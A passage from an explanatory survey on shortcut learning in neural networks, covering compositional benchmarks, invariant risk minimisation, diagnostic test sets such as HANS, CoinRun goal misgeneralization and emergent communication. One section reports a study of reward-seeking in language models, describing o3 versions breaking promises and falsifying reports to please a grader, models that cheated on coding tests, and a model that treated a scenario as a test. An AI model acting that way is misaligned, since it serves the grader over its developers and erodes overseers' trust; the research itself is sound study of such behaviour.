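The same team then did the opposite with COGS, removing some of the 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 proper nouns that appear in training alongside the new words. This lowered scores on the new words, even though the training set stayed the same size. Vocabulary size therefore explains part of the difference between SCAN and COGS scores.

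Patel and colleagues conclude that SCAN understates what ordinary networks can do, though they accept that specialised architectures are more likely to generalise compositionally. People also seem to need less data than networks, since participants in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment had seen only 14 examples.

### Coverage and quantity

Adding verbs makes the data more varied, but a developer's usual remedy is to collect more data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared the effects of variety and quantity on image classifiers. Their networks had to identify two properties of a picture, such as shape and colour. Each property has n possible values, and each value occurs in training with k values of the other property, so the combinatorial coverage is k/n.

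With three values per property and k = 1, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones after the number of training pictures was quadrupled. When k is 1, every red object might be a square and every square red, so a model cannot learn from the pictures which feature goes with which label. As with the stars and moons, adding more examples of the same kind would not solve this.

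The experiments that varied coverage are more informative. Networks that had seen fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on new ones. They reached 60–80% accuracy at moderate coverage, and over 90% on most datasets once coverage passed 75%. Accuracy also improved when each property had more values, even with the total number of pictures held constant.

Uselis and colleagues link this improvement to a change inside the networks. At high coverage, the numbers that represent a picture come close to a sum of one part for each property:

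u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

A network with this structure can work out a combination it has never seen, because

u(red, circle) = u(red, square) − u(blue, square) + u(blue, circle).

If the structure is exact and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are provably enough for perfect accuracy on all the other combinations. The networks tested needed far more because they first had to develop the structure. Large pretrained image models already had some of it and did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved when the data covered more combinations.

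A model trained on the same share of possible combinations can perform very differently on new ones when the vocabulary changes size. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated learner always trained on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of new commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on only 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the number of training commands from 60 to 16, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

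More training data helps in some settings. *-CFQ* (2020) tested larger versions of the CFQ data and found that adding training examples kept reducing errors on new combinations, though those combinations remained difficult at every size.

### Training on many small languages

Changing the training procedure can show whether a network cannot represent a rule or just does not learn it from the data. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original SCAN data. When they updated the whole network in this second round, it did very badly on "jump". When they updated only the layers that represent individual words and actions, it was nearly perfect. The network could therefore represent the rule, but ordinary training on the original data led it away from that solution.

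The meta-learning method that Lake and Baroni published in 2023 discourages memorisation more directly. Word meanings change from one small invented language to the next, so the network can't rely on remembering them and has to work out each new language from a few examples.

This change affects both the training procedure and the variety of the data, so it does not show which made the network about as accurate as people. Patel and colleagues' results suggest that data variety alone can have a large effect.

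Goodale and Mascarenhas also based their criticism on a retest. They changed only which word stood for which colour, and this made the network fail on some queries it had otherwise answered correctly. A fair comparison with people would have to give them the same relabelled queries, because people also make mistakes, and their average score does not show whether those mistakes depend on such arbitrary choices.

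### Splitting a command into steps

A tester can change how a large language model approaches a task without any training, by rewriting the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a two-stage method. Eight worked examples show the model how to break a long command into shorter ones, and 14 more show it how to translate commands into actions. The model then translates the short commands in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

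*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), for example, breaks the command "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". Each step after "look right" either adds only one piece to a phrase the model has already solved or starts a new short phrase.

According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), this method reached 99.7% on SCAN, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. With both methods, the models wrote their answers in a compact Python notation that a script expanded into actions. The notation therefore cannot explain the difference, which must come mainly from the way the new prompts divide the problem.

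The prompts also supply much of the intended rule. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so eight examples are enough to demonstrate how to break down its commands. The result shows that a language model can apply such a procedure reliably, but not that it would have found the procedure on its own.

### Training against a known shortcut

The changes so far were meant to help networks combine parts. Other methods try to stop a model from using a particular kind of cue. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data from at least two sources, or "environments", in which the shortcut is reliable to different degrees. It penalises a model whose scores would need to be larger in one environment and smaller in another. The version that researchers commonly use minimises

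Σ_e [R_e + λ·(dR_e/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Here R_e is the average error in environment e after multiplying the model's scores by w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an irrelevant word agrees with the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in another. A model that uses only this word would do best on the pooled data by assuming 80%, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This is overconfident in the first environment and too cautious in the second. The derivatives are 0.14 and −0.14, so IRM penalizes the model in both environments. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the word. If the word agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments, the derivatives would be zero and IRM would have no effect.

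*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares IRM with ordinary training on three text-classification tasks, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. On test data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, IRM improved accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. In one experiment with book reviews, it raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2%. On ordinary test data, where the shortcut still worked, IRM reduced accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

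Both methods trained only a final layer on the same frozen language model. The ordinary classifier therefore also had the information needed for the better answers, but gave it too little weight.

The study also used real biographies, in which gender was a clue to profession. When the researchers reversed that link in the test data, average accuracy was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. But for attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which was still below chance.

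IRM worked less well when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers linked one actor's name to praise and another's to criticism. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews without added names. A weaker penalty gave a slightly better overall score but left the model more reliant on the names.

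The main practical obstacle to using IRM is the need for suitable environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* cites earlier work on natural language inference in which IRM helped little when researchers used text genres as environments, but did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Testers who can build such environments already know a good deal about the shortcut. IRM may also fail in a fully trained large network, which has enough capacity to satisfy the penalty without dropping the shortcut.

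In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining. For a biography, another model writes one version for each gender and leaves the rest unchanged. The final answer is a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for every version. If the editing is perfect and the weights do not depend on the original gender, the answer cannot depend on it either.

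On two text-classification benchmarks and six language models, averaging predictions over edited inputs often came close to the results of retraining on balanced data. The method requires testers to know the shortcut and to have an editor that changes nothing else. Averaging cannot supply an intended rule that the model never learned, so a large improvement suggests that the model had learned something useful and the shortcut was overriding it.

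### Systematic solutions or fitted fixes?

The later scores support two different readings. The table compares early results with some of the best later ones, mostly from 2021 and 2022.

| Test | Early score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 1.2% | almost 100% | more verbs in training |
| SCAN, longer sequences | 20.8% | 100% | relative positions, with training sequences of up to 26 actions |
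| SCAN | – | 99.7% | language model prompted to work in steps |
| COGS | 35% | 81% | longer training and new settings |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 19% | 20% | relative positions and a Universal Transformer |

The CFQ row covers small Transformers trained from scratch, so it doesn't show what current large language models can do. The pretraining data for those larger models may also have included the public benchmarks, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

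The optimistic reading is that ordinary networks can learn systematic solutions when the data and training favour them. The best evidence for this is the experiment with added verbs. The networks still saw "jump" only once in training and were tested on the same 7,706 commands, so their almost perfect score would be hard to explain by memorising.

On the sceptical reading, researchers have found a separate fix for each benchmark. Relative position encodings help with longer sequences but not with the "jump" test. Using the same weights in every layer helped on the string-editing language but seemed to hurt on COGS. Even a high SCAN score may not require much composition. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simple models do well on some SCAN tests without composing anything in an interesting way, partly because one action in the output hardly depends on another. The models struggled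 when the task was reversed and they had to recover the command from the actions.

One way to decide between the readings is to take a change that works on one benchmark and try it on a task it was not designed for. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) did this with translation in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*. They gave a Transformer two features inspired by convolutional networks: a learned preference for certain distances between words, and a gate that controls how much information from other words gets through. Its score on "jump" rose from 3.4% to 43.0%.

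The change made almost no difference on German–English translation, which had plenty of training data. The standard model scored 34.64 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the modified one scored 34.66. On Nepali and Sinhala, which had much less data, the modified model scored 3.6% to 13.1% higher.

Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test that resembles the "jump" test. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it. In training, "response" occurred only with "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test included "new response", and "new" comes before the noun in French. The modified model translated both words correctly 14% more often, in relative terms, than the standard one.

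Other modifications raised the SCAN score but made ordinary translation worse, including one that replaced the Transformer's self-attention with convolutions. Chaabouni and colleagues kept only the version that did not worsen German–English translation. Their results suggest that a fix developed on SCAN can also help with natural language, mainly where data is scarce or the test requires new combinations, but that a higher SCAN score alone is weak evidence that it will.

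## Building test cases on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree

A failure on held-out combinations can show that a network has not learned the intended rule without showing what it learned instead. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can check for it directly with a diagnostic set, whose examples make that shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The two missing cells of the star and moon table are a simple diagnostic set. The general recipe has four steps:

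1. Name the shortcut precisely enough that it gives a definite answer to every test example. Partial-input baselines and word counts can supply candidates.
2. Write conflict cases, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.
3. Write matched cases, on which the shortcut gives the right answer. They should resemble the conflict cases in everything else, such as vocabulary and length.
4. Score the two groups separately and compare them.

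The matched cases are necessary because a low score on the conflict cases can have causes other than the shortcut. The sentences may be odd, for example, or the model may be bad at the task. Matched cases share these difficulties, so a model that fails because of them should do badly on both groups.

Matched cases also catch models that pass the conflict cases by accident. Suppose that a task has two answers, yes and no, and that the shortcut answers yes to every example in the diagnostic set. Four idealised models would score as follows:

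| Model | Matched cases | Conflict cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the shortcut | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers no | 0% | 100% | 50% |

On the conflict cases alone, a model that always answers no scores as well as one that follows the intended rule. The average score is not much better at telling models apart, because three very different models all get 50%.

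### Sentence pairs that share their words

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) applied this method to natural language inference. Their test set, HANS, targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. A model using any of these shortcuts treats a hypothesis as entailed because it repeats words from the premise.

| Heuristic | Treats as entailed | Matched case | Conflict case |
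|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of the premise's words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words in the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted |
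| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

The models were trained on MultiNLI, where these heuristics usually work. By McCoy and colleagues' count, its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time when it applies. The two narrower heuristics are right about 95% of the time. The training set has 392,702 pairs, so about 7 in every 10,000 contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, too few to affect the score on an i.i.d. test. Even these exceptions may not keep a model from learning the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and a model could handle those with a separate shortcut about negation.

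McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five for matched cases and five for conflict cases, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose words that kept every sentence plausible, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also avoided verbs that rarely appear in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI, since a model might otherwise fail only because it had never seen "believed" followed by a whole clause.

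BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it did as follows:

| Heuristic | Matched cases | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The separate scores show that BERT usually answered "entailment" in both columns, so its 55% average over the six groups, though close to chance, does not reflect guessing. BERT sometimes departed from the heuristics. On pairs like the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists", it correctly rejected the hypothesis 39% of the time. But when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, BERT was always wrong.

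Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, so the heuristics do not seem to explain their errors.

McCoy and colleagues suspected the training data more than BERT's architecture, because earlier work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. They tested this by adding 30,000 examples to the training data, which enlarged it by about 8%. The examples were made from the HANS templates, but none was in HANS itself. BERT then scored 100% on all six groups, and its score on the ordinary test did not fall.

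BERT might have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the training with some of them left out. Its score on sentences with the subject and object swapped still rose from 0% to 100%, but its score on valid passives fell. Before the extra training, BERT correctly judged that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and it was right on every pair of this kind. When the added data contained only passives that did not entail the hypothesis, its score on the valid ones dropped from 100% to 0%. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. Developers who train on cases where the shortcut fails therefore also need to include similar cases where it gives the right answer.

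The extra training also helped on a separate test with comparisons between people or animals, a type of sentence that HANS does not contain. On conflict cases, BERT's score rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and its fur, so a correct answer does not show which one a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

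The original pictures, 160 of ordinary objects and 48 of texture patches, served as matched cases. Geirhos and colleagues used only originals that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise both the object and the texture before the two were in conflict.

They had also tried removing the texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, but these pictures look very different from the photographs in the training data. The networks might have failed for that reason, even if they could use shape in a photograph. The conflict pictures reduce this problem because they contain both shape and texture.

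People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

| | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

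All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so these scores don't show how current vision models behave. The percentages also leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. A network that chose the shape for 11% of pictures, the texture for 39% and something else for 50% would still score 22%. Reporting how often a model chooses neither cue would make such cases visible.

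Texture is a useful clue in ImageNet, the photograph collection that these networks trained on. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, still had the right label among its top five predictions 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues made texture unhelpful by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The same small-patch network scored only 10% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

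After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 classified by shape in 81% of cases, so its architecture had not prevented it from using shape. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion except blurring. But its top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 82.6%, compared with 92.9% after normal training. Another version was trained on both collections and then again on ordinary ImageNet, and it was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than the standard network.

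### Agents that run past the coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, so its shortcut may be a goal that usually coincides with the intended one. A simple example is the game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, its only source of reward. The levels vary in many ways, but the coin is always at the end, so an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

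Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then placed it at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Ordinary levels served as the matched cases. An agent that dies or gets stuck on them lacks the skill to play the game. If an agent completes them but runs past a moved coin, it has the skill but pursues the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

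An agent can also collect the coin by accident if the coin lies in its path. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles, so its score doesn't show that it was usually trying to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues estimated a similar baseline by treating the coin as invisible and counting how often the agent would have touched it.

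Even a clear failure may be consistent with more than one shortcut. The training levels ended in a wall, so the agent could have learned "go to the wall" instead of "go right". To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part that chooses actions.

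Agents pursued the coin much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But such small changes do not always work. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

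### Measuring reliance with existing data

A diagnostic set takes work to write, and its examples may be unlike anything the model will meet in use. For a known shortcut, existing test data may be enough. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, use a method that Mikula and colleagues published in 2024. It splits an i.i.d. test set into examples that the shortcut can solve and examples that it cannot, measures a model's accuracy on each part, and computes

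relative drop = (A_works − A_fails) / A_works,

where A_works is the accuracy where the shortcut works and A_fails is the accuracy where it does not. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut works (600 questions) | 90% | 80% |
| Shortcut fails (400 questions) | 63% | 72% |
| All questions | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| Relative drop | 30% | 10% |

Model A has the higher overall score, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 63% when the shortcut fails, a relative drop of 30%. If the shortcut worked for only a quarter of the questions after deployment, Model A would score about 70% and Model B 74%.

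Unlike well-matched test cases, the two parts of a split test set may also differ in difficulty, so some of the drop in accuracy between them may have nothing to do with the shortcut. This may be true of Gururangan and colleagues' split of SNLI. Comparing models on the same split helps, since they are all tested on the same questions.

Štefánik and colleagues used this measure to check the common practice of testing a model on another dataset for the same task and treating a good score as evidence that it does not rely on shortcuts. They studied question-answering models that pick the answer out of a passage, all trained on the SQuAD dataset. They ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets, and again by their average reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because words near it also appear in the question.

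Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking from the ordinary i.i.d. test on SQuAD had a τ of 0.70 with the ranking by shortcut reliance. Three of the other datasets gave slightly higher values, 0.75 or above, but SearchQA gave only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions only 0.09. An OOD test can therefore be worse than an i.i.d. test at showing which models rely on shortcuts.

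Data from a different source may not contain enough cases on which a shortcut fails. One reason is that different datasets can share a shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and measured how much it relied on the SQuAD shortcuts. The average relative drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, but 15% after training on TriviaQA and 16% after training on SearchQA. However, TriviaQA was one of the best datasets for ranking models by shortcut reliance, so shared shortcuts cannot fully explain the differences.

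### When the shortcut is to please the grader

Conflict cases are harder to build when the shortcut concerns the training process. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both policies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

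Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created the conflict by changing the model's beliefs instead of the task. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these documents, the grader prefers one option, for instance single quotation marks in computer code, while the developer's leadership prefers double ones.
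2. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose each option.

If R is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks, the gap is

R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership single).

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. If the model used single quotation marks 80% of the time in the first condition and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 points. A model with only a general tendency to use single quotation marks would use them equally often in both conditions, so its gap would be zero.

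In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, but the models tended to assume that other parties shared it. A model might then use single quotation marks because it thought its users wanted them too. Giving the parties opposite preferences rules out this explanation. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed the conflict between grader and users, treated it as a test and chose the users' style.

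Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the user, the grader and the developer's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the model, since its original version already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence by itself, and changes in the gap are more informative.

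They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on questions of coding style. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and mixed on the other two.

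Another task tests honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the job only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

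The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. But the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. So believing that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest, while believing that the grader rewards finishing did not make it less honest than before. In both cases it did what it believed the grader wanted, even though leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, on whether the model would falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

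Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The average gap on one coding habit was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat and 33 points in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a small project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not increase reward-seeking.

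### Can more varied training remove shortcuts?

More varied training data reduced reliance on shortcuts in HANS, the repainted photographs and CoinRun. In each case, the new data included examples on which the shortcut gave a wrong answer or earned no reward, so training could correct it. Reward-seeking may never produce such errors. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets a high reward however varied the tasks are.

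Adding conflict cases to the training data does not solve the problem either, because training favours the answers that the grader rewards, even if the developers intended different ones. For pictures of stars and moons, this would be like filling in the two missing cells with labels that follow the position rule.

Variety may even strengthen reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis, based on a simplified mathematical model of training.

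A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, spread evenly across environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward in at most 1,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, and in at most 10 attempts if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts in either case, so adding environments increases its advantage over the narrow tricks.

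In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold reduction in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

Doing what the developers intended also works across environments, as long as the grader rewards it. The argument is therefore a reason to expect variety to favour general strategies over narrow ones, but not a reason to expect reward-seeking over the intended rule. If the grader is always right, which of the two a model learns depends on its inductive bias. If the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, reward-seeking has the advantage. The o3 and Olmo experiments do not show how much variety matters, because they compared models at different stages of training,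 not models trained on more and less varied tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. They intend it as a shared basis for testing what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about why such traits spread.

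## Testing agents that develop their own language

A SCAN command has one correct answer, but when two networks invent a code, no message is right or wrong in itself. Researchers in emergent communication usually hope the networks will name properties of what they see. Any other code that solves the shared task earns the same reward, so a high score doesn't show what the messages mean.

Most of these experiments use a signalling game, which goes back to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played it with photographs:

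1. The game draws photographs of two different things, such as a cat and a car, and marks one as the target.
2. The sender, a neural network, receives both photographs and the information about which is the target. It picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols, none of which means anything at the start.
3. The receiver, a second network, gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks a photograph.
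4. If it picks the target, both networks earn a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded choices more likely.

In other versions, the sender sees only the target or sends several symbols. In a discrimination game, the receiver chooses among candidates, while in a reconstruction game it must rebuild the input from the message alone.

After training on 463 kinds of object, the receivers were right 99% to 100% of the time. To find out what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for them. They then measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group, using 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. In one typical setting, purity was 41%, which is 23 percentage points above chance. They tentatively concluded that the symbols matched human concepts.

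In another version, the two agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so that they could not rely on details of one image. Purity rose to 45%, but the purity expected by chance rose more, so the margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points.

One of their results already suggested a different kind of code. With one type of sender, the agents used only two symbols and still succeeded 99% of the time. If every kind of object had a fixed symbol, two symbols could at best split the objects into halves. Both photographs would then come from the same half about half the time, leaving the receiver to guess, so success could not exceed about 75%. This sender must have been choosing its symbol by comparing the two photographs.

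### Replacing the pictures with noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games and then tested the agents on noise. The agents normally received each picture as 4,096 numbers computed by a pretrained image network. For the test, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these with random numbers. Noise contains no cats or cars, so agents that communicate by naming concepts should do no better than guessing, which wins 50% of games. The table shows the percentage of games the agents won.

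| Trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different photographs | 98 | 83 | 87 |

This test exposes a shortcut when the agents succeed, because the intended rule would have failed, whereas most OOD tests expose one when the model fails. White noise has a right answer here, unlike in a test of a classifier, because one of the two noise inputs is the target.

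Agents could pass the test with a very simple code that compares only the 17th number of each input, using symbol A when the target has the larger value and symbol B when it has the smaller. This works for almost any two inputs, whatever they represent. To look for such comparisons, Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and swapped the target within each pair. The sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of pairs. With 100 symbols, it would also change often under a code that gave each input a fixed name, but they report the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two.

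They also compared how the agents represent images. Each agent turns an image into its own list of numbers. For every pair of images, Bouchacourt and Baroni computed the similarity of the sender's two lists, of the receiver's two lists and of the two original inputs, and then correlated the three sets of similarities. In the game with the same photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between the two agents, but only 0.33 between either agent and the input. In the few runs where the agents failed to communicate, the correlation between them was much lower (0.39), while the sender's correlation with the input was higher (0.58).

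Pictures of the same kind of object became less similar in the sender's representation than they were in the input. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the low correlation with the input, which is that the agents came to treat all dogs alike because they never had to tell one dog from another. In that case, pictures of the same kind of object should have become more similar.

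The noise test shows that the agents can succeed without concepts, but it doesn't rule out that they used concepts when they saw photographs. Agents trained on identical photographs won 72% of games with different ones, so something carried over from one photograph of a cat to another. This may only be because the image network produces similar numbers for pictures of similar things.

### Codes that leave things out

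Discrimination games are especially open to such codes, as Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. They call a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than inputs in general:

average of Var(X | message) < Var(X).

Suppose the inputs are the numbers −3, −1, 1 and 3, all equally likely, and there are two messages. The variance of the inputs is 5. A code that groups −3 with −1 and 1 with 3 is consistent because the variance within each message is only 1. A code that groups −3 with 3 and −1 with 1 is not consistent because the variances within its messages are 9 and 1, which average 5, the same as the variance of the inputs.

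In a discrimination game with two randomly drawn candidates, the agents win 75% of the time with either code, because each message covers half the inputs. In a reconstruction game, the receiver's loss is the squared distance between its guess and the input, which averages 1 with the first code and 5 with the second. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every optimal code in a reconstruction game is consistent, while an optimal code in a discrimination game need not be. Their main proof covers senders that see only the target, so it supports the noise result but doesn't fully explain it.

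Agents can also win by describing only part of the target. Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, used objects with five features, each with four possible values. Their agents identified the target among two candidates 98.6% of the time with about 50 messages for 1,024 objects. In each run, the messages carried much more information about three of the features than about the other two. Two random objects match on a given set of three features in only one of 64 pairs, and the receiver can then guess between them, so a code for three features could win 99.2% of games. A test for this shortcut would use pairs that differ only in the neglected features.

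When one feature had the same value in 75% of objects, the agents almost ignored it. The feature did little to identify the target, so ignoring it hurt their performance only slightly.

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents relied on features that usually occur together. They described each object by 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a tail or wheels. The receiving agent chose among five candidates. With the longest messages, the agents succeeded 98.5% of the time on training objects and 81.6% on new objects of the same sort.

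The researchers then built "chimeras", objects with randomly combined attributes, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels. Success fell to 47.0% when they drew attributes according to how common each one was, and to 42.6% when they drew all attributes with equal probability. Guessing would give 20%. In real objects, a few attributes imply many others, so a partial description is often enough. Chimeras lack these links between attributes, but they are also stranger inputs, which may explain some of the drop.

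More recent agents still fail when a short description is no longer enough. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, trained agents on pictures of single objects and tested them on pictures of two. They also tested agents on candidates from the same class, such as several breeds of dog. Accuracy fell in both cases. They then gave the sender a module for reading its own messages, which it uses to adjust how it describes things before it sends anything. This improved accuracy, and some messages became more detailed.

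### Held-out combinations and small input spaces

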